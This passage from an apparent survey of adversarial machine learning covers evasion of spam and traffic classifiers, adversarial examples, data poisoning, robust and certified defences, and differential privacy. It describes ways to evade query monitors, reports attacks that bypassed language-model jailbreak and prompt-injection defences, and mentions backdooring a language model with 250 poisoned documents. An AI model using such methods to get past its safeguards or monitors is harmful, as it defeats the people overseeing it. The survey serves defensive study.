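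In tests on the Hotmail filters, this method needed a median of 23 word changes and 261,000 queries against naive Bayes, and 10 changes and 119,000 queries against maximum entropy. When the attacker tried only the 1,000 most common words, the queries fell to 25,000 and 10,000, while the changes rose to 34 and 12. The number of changes was never more than 1.5 times the minimum. These figures leave out the 16% of attempts against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy in which the attacker never found a starting point.

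### Searching in many directions

*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson et al., 2010) and a later, longer paper from the same Berkeley group, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein et al., 2010), extended the theory to a larger family of classifiers. A classifier is convex-inducing if either the region it flags or the region it accepts is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. With a linear classifier, both regions are convex. A simple detector that accepts everything within a fixed distance of the mean is also convex-inducing, because its accepted region is a ball.

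Suppose the flagged region is convex, and the attacker wants to know whether any item with a cost of at most 3 gets through. With two features that each cost 1 per unit to change, these items form a diamond around the ideal item, with corners at (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3). The attacker needs at most four queries, one for each corner. If the classifier flags all four, it must also flag everything else in the diamond, such as (1, 2), which lies on the line from (3, 0) to (0, 3). If it accepts a corner, the attacker has found an item that gets through at a cost of 3. With D features there are 2D corners, since the attacker can raise or lower each feature.

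The attacker can then narrow down the lowest cost by binary search. Because the aim is to get within a factor of the minimum, the search halves the range of the logarithm of the cost, which means testing the geometric mean of the current bounds. If the cost starts between C⁺ and C⁻, the number of steps is

L = log₂ [ log₂(C⁻/C⁺) / log₂(1 + ε) ], rounded up

Suppose the cost lies between 1 and 1,024 and ε is 0.1. The attacker first tests an item at a cost of 32. If it passes, the next test is at about 5.7; otherwise, it is at about 181. The formula gives log₂(10/0.1375) ≈ 6.2, so seven steps are enough. With 100 features there are 200 directions, so the attacker needs at most 7 × 200 = 1,400 queries.

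There are shortcuts. Once an item passes at some cost, the attacker can skip the remaining directions at that cost, and can permanently drop any direction already flagged there, because it can't contain a cheaper disguise. Nelson and colleagues also give a mixed strategy, which searches one direction for several steps before checking the others. It needs at most

L + (2⌈√L⌉ + 1) × 2D

queries, where ⌈√L⌉ is the square root of L, rounded up. In the example this is 1,407, so the mixed strategy doesn't improve on the guarantee. It helps when the attacker wants more precision. With ε = 0.0002, L is 16, and the maximum falls from 3,200 queries to 1,816. No method can guarantee success with fewer than D queries, or 100 in the example.

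If the accepted region is convex instead, checking corners isn't enough, because the diamond may touch that region along an edge. The attacker can use a random walk to sample the accepted region and repeatedly cut away the part farther from the ideal item. This succeeds with high probability, but the number of queries grows roughly as D⁵. The traffic detector has a convex accepted region and 54 features, so D⁵ is about 459 million. At one query per five-minute time slice, that many queries would take over 4,000 years, though an attacker who knew more about the detector would need far fewer.

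### Other ways to measure cost

These results depend heavily on how the attacker measures cost. The sum of weighted changes is an ℓ₁ cost. The general ℓₚ cost raises each change to the power p, takes the weighted sum, and then takes the pth root. A larger p penalizes one big change more relative to many small ones.

| Cost | If the flagged region is convex | If the accepted region is convex |
|---|---|---|
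| p < 1 | Efficient for any ε | No efficient general method known |
| p = 1 | Efficient for any ε | Efficient for any ε, with high probability |
| p > 1 | Exponential in D if ε < 2^((p−1)/p) − 1; efficient if ε > D^((p−1)/p) − 1 | Efficient for any ε, with high probability |
| p = 2 | Exponential in D for any fixed ε | Efficient for any ε, with high probability |
| p = ∞ | Exponential in D if ε < 1; efficient if ε > D − 1 | Efficient for any ε, with high probability |

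"Efficient" here means that the number of queries is polynomial in D and L. The results assume that the classifier is fixed and always gives the same answer to the same query, that the attacker can submit any combination of features, and that the lowest cost is above zero.

For p = 2 and a convex flagged region, Nelson and colleagues prove that any method needs, in the worst case, at least

[ (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1) ]^((D−2)/2)

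queries. With 100 features and ε = 0.1, this is about 10³⁷, compared with 1,400 for the ℓ₁ cost. The reason is that the items within a given ℓ₂ cost form a round ball with no corners to check. The classifier might accept a thin slice off one side of the ball and flag the rest, and the attacker would have to query points all over the surface to be sure of finding it. An attacker with 100 features who is content to pay a little over ten times the minimum can still use the 200 directions.

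### Why evading is easier than reconstructing

The number of queries needed to reconstruct a convex region generally grows exponentially with the number of features. Evasion can take far fewer because the attacker only needs one good item. After the 1,400 queries in the example, many different boundaries would still fit the answers. The attacker doesn't know which boundary is real, but has found an item that would be accepted, and close to the best choice, under all of them.

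A defender can't assume that a classifier that is hard to copy is also hard to evade. The original method for evading linear classifiers estimated the whole boundary, but searching directly for an input that evades detection takes fewer queries, even for linear classifiers.

### What the theory leaves out

Huang and colleagues questioned how well this theory describes real attackers. A polynomial number of queries can still be far too many. A spam filter may have hundreds of thousands of features, and an attacker who insists on a guarantee needs at least as many queries as features, even against a linear filter.

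Real attackers rarely need a guarantee that they have found a near-optimal item. A spammer whose readable message gets through can stop searching, even if a slightly better one exists. Huang and colleagues therefore suggested asking how far an attacker can reduce the cost with a fixed number of queries. An exponential lower bound on queries doesn't determine this, since it shows only that a near-optimal item is hard to find for some classifiers in the family.

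Other simplifications favour the attacker. Real attackers have to send actual objects rather than lists of features, and may see only some of the classifier's verdicts. The search is also easy to notice, because the attacker sends hundreds of variations on the item they want to use. Nelson and colleagues deliberately ignored this because they wanted to analyse the best possible attack.

Two possible defences were to randomise the classifier and to give misleading answers to suspected probes. Battista Biggio and colleagues had found that a filter combining many randomly varied classifiers was harder to evade, but nobody had proved that randomisation forces an attacker to make more queries. Lowd and Meek had pointed out that an attacker can repeat a query and average the answers. If a filter gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, independently each time, the majority of 15 answers is wrong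 only about 0.4% of the time. Such a filter would also misclassify a fifth of everyone's mail. Retraining defeated Lowd and Meek's attacks, but they tested it only against word lists that the retrained filters had already seen. In 2011, Huang and colleagues knew of no proven defence against evasion.

### Adversarial examples

In 2013, Biggio and colleagues used gradients to evade support vector machines and neural networks. At the end of that year, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small to see could make a deep neural network misclassify a photograph. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

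A year later, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy offered an explanation based on the number of features. Suppose a linear classifier has 150,528 inputs, one for each colour value in a modest photograph, with an average weight of 0.001 in absolute terms. Changing one value by a single level out of 255 hardly affects the score. But changing every value by one level, each in the direction that raises the score, raises it by about 150. Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same attack to work. Their attack calculates

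x + ε × sign(g)

where g is the gradient of the classifier's loss, and sign(g) is +1 or −1 for each value.

An ℓ∞ limit restricts only the largest change to any feature, so the attacker has no reason to leave the other features unchanged. Under an ℓ₁ cost, by contrast, the best attack on a linear classifier changes only one feature.

Attackers who see only the labels can also find adversarial examples. In 2017, Wieland Brendel, Jonas Rauber and Matthias Bethge published the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that the network already labels the way the attacker wants. It then moves step by step towards the original image while keeping that label. In 2019, Jianbo Chen, Michael Jordan and Martin Wainwright published HopSkipJump, which chooses its steps more carefully. It makes many small random changes to an image on the boundary between labels and checks the label after each one. The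 average direction of the changes that keep the wrong label, minus the average of the others, approximates the gradient.

This is essentially Lowd and Meek's problem with changes measured by ℓ₂ distance, which can be intractable in the worst case. The attacks still work because a trained network's decision boundary is usually smooth enough for local tests to show which direction to move, and because the attacks don't have to prove that their result is close to the minimum distance.

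### Defences now

The most widely used defence, adversarial training, develops Dalvi and colleagues' idea of anticipating the attacker. In the version that Aleksander Mądry and colleagues proposed in 2017, the defender looks for parameters θ that minimise the average of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y)

At each training step, the defender attacks the current network and trains it on the altered images. The attacks therefore change with the network, whereas Dalvi and colleagues designed their filter to counter an attack on its predecessor.

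Progress has been slow even on small images. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255 (an ℓ∞ limit), compared with about 94% on unaltered images. They predicted that larger networks and datasets would raise accuracy under attack to no more than about 90%, roughly what people scored on attacked images.

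Randomisation has had mixed results as a defence. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recent defences and found that seven worked mainly by making gradients hard to compute, some through randomness. Their attacks fully defeated six of the seven and partly defeated the other. They overcame the randomness by averaging the gradient over many runs.

Randomised smoothing uses noise differently, and comes with a proof. The defender classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and takes the most common label. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that this label can't change as long as the attacker alters the image by an ℓ₂ distance of less than

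R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p (which must exceed one half) is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. The guarantee doesn't depend on hiding anything from the attacker.

These guarantees cover only small changes. Cohen and colleagues guaranteed correct labels for 49% of ImageNet photographs against changes of up to 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over a photograph's 150,528 values, alters each by about a third of one brightness level. The defender also has to estimate p from many noisy copies, which makes each classification much slower.

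Query monitoring detects an attacker's search by storing recent queries and blocking an account, or rejecting a query, when too many are nearly identical. This stopped the standard query attacks almost completely. In 2023, however, Ryan Feng and colleagues adapted six of those attacks to find how different queries must be to avoid detection, and to keep them at least that far apart. The attacks' success rates against recent monitors rose from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets.

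Monitoring may still make attacks harder. Edoardo Debenedetti, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr pointed out in 2023 that a flagged query hurts an attacker more than an accepted one, since it can get an account suspended. They redesigned several attacks to send 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, but the redesigned attacks often needed many more queries overall.

The 2025 NIST report lists three kinds of defence that have held up against evasion: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which proves mathematically that a network's output can't change within some range of inputs. All three require extra computation and tend to reduce accuracy on ordinary items.

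A defence can be useful even if some attacks still succeed. The 2025 study of a production malware detector examined the model Gmail uses to identify file types and send each file to a suitable scanner. Changing 13 bytes of a malicious file fooled the model 90% of the time. After the researchers strengthened the model, an attacker who could change 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time, and Google deployed the new version.

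Defences for language models have done worse against determined attackers. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 such defences. Some were meant to stop users from talking a model into breaking its rules, and others to stop it from obeying instructions hidden in the text it reads. Most of the designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. By tailoring their attacks to each defence, Nasr and colleagues got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

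## Cleaning the training data and hardening the learner

Adversarial training and randomised smoothing deal with altered inputs to a finished classifier, not with poisoned training data. Huang and colleagues describe two strategies against causative attacks. Data sanitisation removes suspect items before learning starts, which works only if the defender can recognise bad items. Robust learning leaves them in but uses a method that limits how much they can change the result, and it works only if bad items make up a small share of the data.

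### Proposals from 2006

Barreno and colleagues had already suggested several defences in 2006. Their main one against causative attacks was regularisation, which adds a penalty for complicated rules to the learner's optimisation:

f* = the rule f in F that minimises Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λJ(f)

The penalty J(f) might be the sum of the squares of the rule's parameters, and λ sets its weight. The penalty smooths the rule and can express what the designer already knows. The learned rule then depends less on all the training data, including the attacker's.

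The smoothing in SpamBayes works in much the same way, because the weight s pulls each word's score towards neutral. If the designer raised s from 1 to 100, the 100 attack messages in the earlier example would raise a rare word's score to only 0.74, instead of 0.98. However, a word found in ten spam messages and no legitimate ones would score 0.55 instead of 0.95, and SpamBayes ignores scores that close to neutral. A spammer could use a new word in about 25 messages before it affected the filter's decisions.

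Barreno and colleagues also proposed disinformation, in which the defender misleads the attacker about the state of the learner. For example, the defender could make it look as if a detector had never trained on a certain intrusion. A sudden rise in attempts at that intrusion would then reveal an attacker. They also suggested varying the decision boundary at random, which might hinder an attacker who needs to get one particular item across it but would cause more errors on ordinary items.

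Finally, they suggested testing each newly trained learner on known intrusions and variants of them. An unusually high number of misses could mean that someone had tampered with the training data, though the test wouldn't show which items to remove.

### Reject On Negative Impact

The Berkeley group's Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) defence tests each training message separately. Nelson describes the procedure:

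1. Take a collection of messages with trusted labels and set some of them aside for calibration.
2. From the rest, draw several pairs of small sets, each with a training set and a quiz set.
3. For each candidate message, train one filter on the training set alone and another on the training set plus the candidate. Compare how many legitimate messages and how many spam messages the two filters get right on the quiz set, and average the changes over the pairs.
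4. Do the same for the calibration messages, to see how much an ordinary message changes the results.
5. Reject the candidate if either of its average changes is more than three standard deviations below the median for the calibration messages.

Nelson used 50 calibration messages and three pairs of training and quiz sets, with 100 messages in each set. These sets are small enough to make the effect of a single message visible. If a word occurs in one of 50 legitimate training messages and in no spam, one dictionary message raises the word's score from 0.25 to about 0.50. If it occurs in 100 of 5,000 legitimate messages, the same share, one dictionary message raises its score only from 0.005 to 0.015.

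RONI rejected every dictionary message, and the damage each one did was more than five standard deviations from the median. The table shows the share of legitimate mail that SpamBayes classified correctly when attack messages made up 1% of an inbox of about 1,000.

| Attack | Without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 95% |
| Aspell dictionary | 66% | 95% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 95% |
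| Optimal (simulated) | 4.6% | 95% |

The figures with RONI are all the same because RONI removes the attack messages, leaving the filter with the same training data each time.

The drop from 98% to 95% without an attack is a side effect of RONI, which wrongly rejected 2.8% of ordinary legitimate messages and 3.1% of ordinary spam, leaving the filter with less to learn from. Most of the extra errors were "unsure" verdicts, and only 0.3% of legitimate mail went to the spam folder. The share of spam the filter caught rose from 80% to 87%. Nelson suggests that training on some ordinary messages hurts the filter more than it helps.

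A smaller experiment by Nelson and colleagues in 2008 had given the same result for dictionary attacks, using training sets of 20 messages and quiz sets of 50. Adding a dictionary message to the training set reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8, while adding an ordinary spam message reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between these two figures separated all the dictionary messages from all the ordinary spam.

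### Why focused attacks get through

RONI did much worse against focused attacks, which try to block one message that has not arrived yet. The next table shows how often the targeted message still reached the inbox in 35 such attacks, again with 1% of the training data poisoned.

| Share of the target's words the attacker guessed | Delivered without RONI | Delivered with RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
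| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

A dictionary message changes the scores of so many words that it also makes the filter less accurate on quiz messages. A focused attack changes only the scores of words that the attacker expects in the target, and few of these may occur in the quiz set. RONI removed 7% of the focused attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. Knowing more of the words makes the attack slightly easier to detect because a longer list overlaps more with other mail.

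A defender who expected an attack on competing bids could put old bids in the quiz set. But the defender would have to guess the attacker's target, and an attacker can target any message.

### Computing time and trusted data

Testing 1,000 candidates and 50 calibration messages on three training sets requires training 3,150 filters, plus three without any candidate. Each filter labels 100 quiz messages, for a total of about 315,000 labels. This is feasible with SpamBayes because training on one more message only requires adding to some counts. If each training run took an hour, the same procedure would take more than four months on one machine.

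RONI also needs a clean collection to start from. Suppose ordinary messages have no effect on the quiz results and all attack messages do equal damage. If six of the 50 calibration messages are attack messages, RONI still rejects new ones. If seven are, the standard deviation is large enough that the damage from an attack message falls within the permitted range, and RONI accepts all new attack messages.

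Nelson points out that RONI may also slow learning. A new type of spam can look more like legitimate mail than like older spam, so training on it may at first cause errors on the quiz set. RONI would then reject the messages the filter needs to learn from.

### The breakdown point

Another early defence left the attack messages in the training data and adjusted the filter's two thresholds instead. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as legitimate mail, so Nelson and colleagues trained a filter on half the data, scored the other half, and chose the thresholds that best separated the two classes. With these thresholds, dictionary attacks never sent legitimate mail to the spam folder. But the attacks also made the scores of the two classes harder to separate, so the filter labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1% of the data.

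Robust statistics, which dates from the 1960s, changes how the scores or estimates themselves depend on the data. One of its main measures is the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that an attacker must control to move a result as far as they like. In the earlier example with the numbers from 1 to 101, an attacker can move the mean anywhere by replacing one number, but must replace 51 to do the same to the median. As the amount of data grows, the mean's breakdown point approaches zero, while the median's stays at 50%. No sensible estimate of a typical value can do better, because an attacker who controls more than half the data can make the honest points look like the outliers.

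A result can still be badly wrong when the share of corrupted data is below the breakdown point. If the data are the numbers from 1 to 101 and an attacker replaces 1 to 10 with a million each, the median rises from 51 to 61. Replacing 1 to 50 raises it to 101, the largest honest value.

The influence function measures the effect of a tiny amount of bad data at a point z:

IF(z) = the limit, as ε approaches 0, of [H((1 − ε)F + εΔ(z)) − H(F)] / ε

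Here H is the method, F is the distribution of the clean data, and Δ(z) is the distribution with all its weight on z. The influence of z on the mean is z minus the mean of the clean data, which grows without limit as z moves away, while its influence on the median stays bounded. However, when the clean data is normally distributed, the median needs about 57% more points than the mean to be equally precise.

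### Antidote

The traffic detector's normal subspace consists of the directions in which past traffic had the highest variance. Like the mean, the variance has a breakdown point of zero. The Berkeley group's alternative detector, Antidote, replaces it with the median absolute deviation (MAD):

MAD = the median of |rᵢ − median(r)|

Multiplied by about 1.48, the MAD equals the standard deviation for normally distributed data, but its breakdown point is 50%.

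In the example with two links, bursts of 40 units in 1% of the time slices were enough to turn the main component from link A to link B. If the traffic is normally distributed, the same bursts leave B's scaled MAD at about 1, compared with 3 for A, so the component stays on A. But if the attacker adds 8 units to half the slices, B's scaled MAD rises to about 6, and the component turns towards B.

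To find its subspace, Antidote first centres the data on the spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data points. No formula gives the direction with the highest MAD, so Antidote uses a search method called PCA-Grid, which tries a grid of angles around the best direction so far and then a finer grid. Antidote then removes the variation along the direction it finds and repeats the search for the next component.

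Antidote also sets the alarm threshold differently. The original formula assumes that the remainders, the parts of the traffic outside the normal subspace, follow a Gaussian distribution. Nelson found more extreme values than a Gaussian predicts, and with the new subspace the old formula would have flagged far too much normal traffic. Antidote instead fits a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values, using the median and MAD of the squared remainders.

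At every level of chaff from the locally informed attacker, Antidote missed about half as many floods as the original detector. It was slightly worse than the original without chaff, but better once chaff raised average traffic by 5%. After ten weeks of gradual poisoning, in which the attacker increased traffic by 2% a week, Antidote missed fewer than 20% of floods, while the original missed more than half.

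These results probably make Antidote look stronger than it is, because the group had designed the attacks for the original detector. The globally informed attack, the most effective against the original, was the least effective against Antidote. Random chaff worked as well as before. It shifts about half the time slices by a constant amount, and no method based on medians can easily distinguish the normal half from the shifted half. A fair test would have used chaff optimised against the MAD.

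### The Kearns–Li limit

Some attacks are too large for any learner to withstand. Kearns and Li showed that if an attacker controls a share β of the training examples, a learner cannot in general guarantee an error rate below ε when

β ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

For a target of 5%, the attacker's share therefore has to stay below about 4.8%.

A small example shows where this number comes from. Suppose 5 of 100 honest messages come from one new sender and are legitimate. The attacker adds five copies of these messages labeled as spam, so the training data has five examples with each label. The learner would have the same data if the sender's messages were really spam and the attacker had added five copies labeled legitimate. It can only guess which label is right, and if it guesses wrong, its error rate is 5%. The attacker has supplied 5 of 105 messages, or 4.8%.

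The limit assumes that the learner must handle any distribution of honest data, that the attacker can give their examples either label, and that the learner has no trusted data. It may not hold if these assumptions change. If the attacker could only supply messages labeled as spam, as in the dictionary attack, the five legitimate labels would have to be honest. A single trusted message from the new sender would also be enough for the learner to choose the right label.

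The limit accounts for only a small part of the damage to SpamBayes. When an attacker controls 1% of the training data, the lowest error rate possible under the limit is about 1%. The large Usenet attack made SpamBayes misclassify 37% of legitimate messages, or about 18% of all mail if half of it is spam. Nelson notes that the limit is exact for some families of rules, but a practical spam filter may not be able to reach it.

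### Poison that looks normal

Sanitisation and robust statistics both work best against data that stands out. In 2018, Pang Wei Koh, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang built attacks using poisoned data that was harder to detect. They treated the defender's outlier tests as constraints and searched for the most damaging points that would pass them. They also placed the poisoned points close together, so that each had near neighbours and looked less unusual. With 3% poisoned data, they raised the error rate of a classifier trained on Enron emails from 3% to 24%. The same outlier tests stopped earlier attacks that weren't designed to evade them.

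Removing the points that fit worst can help the attacker. Suppose a learner estimates an average from 80 honest readings, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the attacker adds 20 readings of 1.5. The average of all 100 is 0.3. A defender who knows that 20 readings are bad discards the 20 furthest from this average. But the attacker's readings are only 1.2 away, and about 20 honest readings are further away, about 15 of them on the low side. The defender therefore discards honest readings and keeps all the bad ones, which raises the average to about 0.5. Repeating the step raises it to about 0.6, twice the error with no defence. Using the median of all 100 readings doesn't help either, since it is 0.32.

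Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, found the same effect in regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. Their attacker chooses poisoned points to maximise

α × (the model's error on honest data) − (1 − α) × (the risk of detection)

The risk is lowest when the points lie above or below the line that fits the clean data, at a distance equal to the typical error of honest points. With α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and with α = 0.1 mostly about stealth. The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence.

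The researchers predicted loan interest rates, heart disease, house prices and energy use. They tested three established defences, including TRIM, which repeatedly fits the model to the points with the smallest errors, much as in the example above. When α was 0.1, the predictions were worse with most of the defences than with no defence.

Without a defence, stealthy attacks did less damage than obvious ones, so a defence had less to repair and the loss of honest data mattered more. A stealthy attacker also needs more poisoned points to do the same damage. Some defences failed only when the poisoned share of the data was large, say above 15%, which would be hard to reach in most people's mail. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that such shares are realistic for sensor networks, because devices from the same supplier often have the same security flaw.

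They also propose BayesClean, a defence that fits a Bayesian linear model and rejects points outside the range of plausible values the model gives with each prediction. Poisoned points that disagree with the honest ones widen this range, so BayesClean discards fewer honest points as the poisoned share grows. Unlike TRIM, it doesn't require the number of poisoned points as an input. It did better than most other defences when more than 20 to 30% of the data was poisoned. But the attacker in these tests did not know about BayesClean, so the results don't show how it would do against an attack designed to defeat it. A defence that used a small set of trusted data also did well, except on house prices.

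Screening has similar limits for language models. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proven limit on the damage any attack of a given size can do, even if the attacker knows the defence. In 2017, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang calculated approximate upper limits on the damage to a learner that removes outliers before training. They found that two image datasets were hard to poison, but that an attacker could raise the error rate on a dataset of film reviews from 12% to 23% by adding 3% poisoned data.

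Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed a simpler kind of proof in 2020. The defender uses a fixed rule to divide the training data into separate groups, trains a classifier on each group, and takes a majority vote. Each item goes into only one group, so adding an item can change at most one vote. Suppose 101 spam filters vote on a message, and 70 classify it as legitimate. An attacker would need to add at least 20 training messages to reverse the result, because 19 could only narrow the vote to 51 against 50.

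The proof doesn't depend on recognising the poisoned data, so it also covers poison that looks normal. However, each classifier is less accurate because it trains on only a small part of the data. On a standard collection of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee that the predictions for at least half the test images would stay the same even if an attacker added more than 500 training images. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, they could guarantee this for nine added images. Differential privacy gives a related guarantee, which also weakens as the number of poisoned records grows.

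SEVER, one of the defences that did badly in the regression tests, has a mathematical guarantee, but Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that the guarantee depends on assumptions that rarely hold in practice, where attackers try to avoid detection.

Voting needs few assumptions, but defending against many poisoned items requires training a very large number of models. Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents to put a backdoor in a language model. To guarantee a majority vote against 250 added documents, a developer would have to train at least 501 models on separate parts of the data, and with 501 the guarantee would hold only when all of them agreed.

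## Privacy as a security property, and differential privacy

A classifier can label every message correctly and still reveal whose data it learned from. Suppose a firm's employees share one SpamBayes filter, and the firm secretly plans to buy a company called Falconbridge. If no training message contains that name, the name's score is 0.5 and the filter ignores it. If one employee has received a single legitimate message mentioning it, the score is 0.25 and the filter treats the name as evidence of legitimate mail. An outsider who can see the filter's verdicts could send a borderline message with and without the name, and learn that someone at the firm has received mail about Falconbridge.

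Huang and colleagues added privacy to the classification to cover this kind of harm. In an exploratory privacy attack, the attacker queries a finished model or studies its published parameters. In a causative attack, the attacker also supplies some of the training data so that the learner reveals more about other people's records.

Cryptographic methods let several parties train a model together without showing each other their data, but the finished model can still leak information about that data. Removing names from a dataset also often fails to protect privacy. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate, 2009) cites a study of anonymised Netflix film ratings in which a few ratings and their approximate dates were enough to identify a customer.

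### Membership inference

In membership inference, the attacker has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. Membership can be sensitive in itself, for example if the training data comes from patients with a rare disease.

Training reduces a model's loss on its training examples, and a simple attack exploits this. The attacker calculates the model's loss on the record and guesses that it was in the training data if the loss is below a threshold, such as the average training loss. A more careful attack, LiRA, accounts for some records being easier to predict than others. The attacker trains similar models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the real model's output fits better. According to NIST, other versions work even if the attacker sees only the predicted labels.

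Unusual records are the most exposed, because a model can predict a typical record well without having seen it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy technologies, notes that models tend to memorise rare classes, which makes members of minorities easy targets.

### Reconstruction from noisy answers

A reconstruction attack recovers the contents of records. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, studied a database that holds one secret bit for each of n people, such as whether they have a disease. The attacker already knows everything else about them and asks how many people in various groups have the disease. The database adds error to each answer.

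*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains two versions of the attack. In the first, the attacker asks for a count for every possible group and then picks any list of secrets consistent with all the answers. Suppose there are 1,000 people, the secret is whether each one is sick, and each answer is off by at most 50. If the list wrongly marked more than 100 sick people as healthy, the attacker would have asked about exactly that group. The true count for the group is over 100 and the list's count is 0, so no answer could be within 50 of both. The list therefore has at most 100 errors of this kind and, by the same argument, at most 100 of the opposite kind. The attacker gets at least 800 secrets right.

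The first version of the attack needs 2ⁿ questions, where n is the number of people in the database, which is impossible for 1,000 people. The second needs only a number of random questions proportional to n, and an ordinary computer can process the answers. But it works only if the errors are well below √n, or about 32 for 1,000 people. To prevent this attack, a database that answers that many questions must add errors of at least roughly this size. These errors are proportionally smaller in large databases, since √n is 3% of a thousand people but only 0.1% of a million.

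Resisting reconstruction doesn't guarantee privacy. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a database that discards a random half of its records and answers queries using the rest. Nobody can reconstruct the discarded half, but the answers can expose everyone in the half that was kept.

### The definition

Earlier definitions of privacy mostly described what published data should look like, and attackers with outside knowledge got around them. In 2006, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed differential privacy, which is a property of the procedure that produces the output. Let M be a randomised procedure, such as a learner that adds noise, and call two databases neighbours if they differ in one row. M is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbours D₁ and D₂ and every possible output t,

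ln [ P(M(D₁) = t) / P(M(D₂) = t) ] ≤ ε

In words, changing one person's record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. The factor is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 2.7 for ε = 1 and 148 for ε = 5. (For continuous outputs, probability densities replace the probabilities.)

The probabilities come only from the randomness in M, and the condition must hold for every pair of neighbours, however unlikely. An ordinary learner such as SpamBayes can't satisfy it for any ε because it has no randomness. If changing one record changes its output, the probability of the old output falls from 1 to 0.

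### Adding noise to an average

The standard way to make a number private is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, whose density at z is proportional to e^(−|z|/b). The scale b has to match the sensitivity of the number, meaning the most that one record can change it:

b = sensitivity / ε

Suppose the number is the mean of 1,000 values between 0 and 1. Changing one value moves the mean by at most 0.001, so ε = 0.5 requires noise of scale 0.002. This works because the density at any published answer depends on the answer's distance from the true mean, and changing one value changes that distance by at most 0.001. The density therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(0.001/0.002) = e^0.5, or about 1.65.

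The average error from the noise is 0.002. If the 1,000 people are a random sample and their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the sample mean already has a standard error of about 0.009, so the noise makes the estimate only slightly less accurate. With ten people, the noise would have a scale of 0.2 and the answer would be nearly useless. The values also need known limits. One very large income could move an average by any amount, so the operator has to cap incomes first.

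### An attacker who knows every record but one

Huang and colleagues test the definition against a very powerful attacker, who knows all the rows except the last and has unlimited computing power. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. For each possible value of the last row, calculate how the mechanism's answers would be distributed.
2. Query the real mechanism and record its answers.
3. Choose the value whose distribution fits these answers best.

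In the example, suppose each value is 1 if the person has a disease and 0 otherwise, and the attacker knows that 400 of the other 999 people have it. The true mean is then either 0.400 or 0.401, so an exact answer would reveal whether the remaining person has the disease. With noise of scale 0.002, an attacker who initially thought both values equally likely can become at most 62% sure of either one. If they always guess the more likely value, they are right 61% of the time, compared with 50% without the noisy answer.

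In the causative version, the attacker chooses the other 999 rows. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the definition covers all neighbouring databases, including any the attacker designs.

### What the attacker still learns

Huang and colleagues write that this attacker "cannot learn any additional information" about the last row from a sublinear number of answers (one that grows more slowly than n). This is too strong, because the definition only limits how much the attacker learns, and an attacker who goes from 50% to 62% has learned something. A few lines later, they more accurately claim that the attack fails with high probability if ε is small enough.

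The limit also weakens with every answer. If the mechanism adds fresh noise each time, the factors multiply, so k answers with the same ε allow a total factor of up to e^(kε), a rule called basic composition. Fifty answers at ε = 0.1 allow a factor of up to e⁵, or about 148. In the worst case, an attacker who thought there was a 1% chance that someone had the disease could become 60% sure, and one who started at 50% could become 99% sure.

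An attacker usually learns less than this, because some answers favor one possibility and some the other. With Laplace noise and ε = 0.1 for each answer, the attacker's best guess is right about 64% of the time after 50 answers to the same question and about 94% of the time after 1,000. These figures don't depend on the number of rows, because the noise shrinks along with the sensitivity. For a database of a million people, 1,000 is the square root of the number of rows, so limiting an attacker to a sublinear number of queries doesn't protect privacy by itself.

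Dwork and Nissim's *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* summarises the 2003 result that a database answering more than a sublinear number of queries needs so much noise to prevent a breach that it becomes almost useless. Operators therefore set a total privacy budget. To keep the total at ε = 0.5 over 50 answers, the operator of the 1,000-person database would give each answer ε = 0.01, which requires noise of scale 0.1.

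A slightly weaker definition makes the budget go further. It requires, for any set S of outputs, that

P(M(D₁) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D₂) in S) + δ

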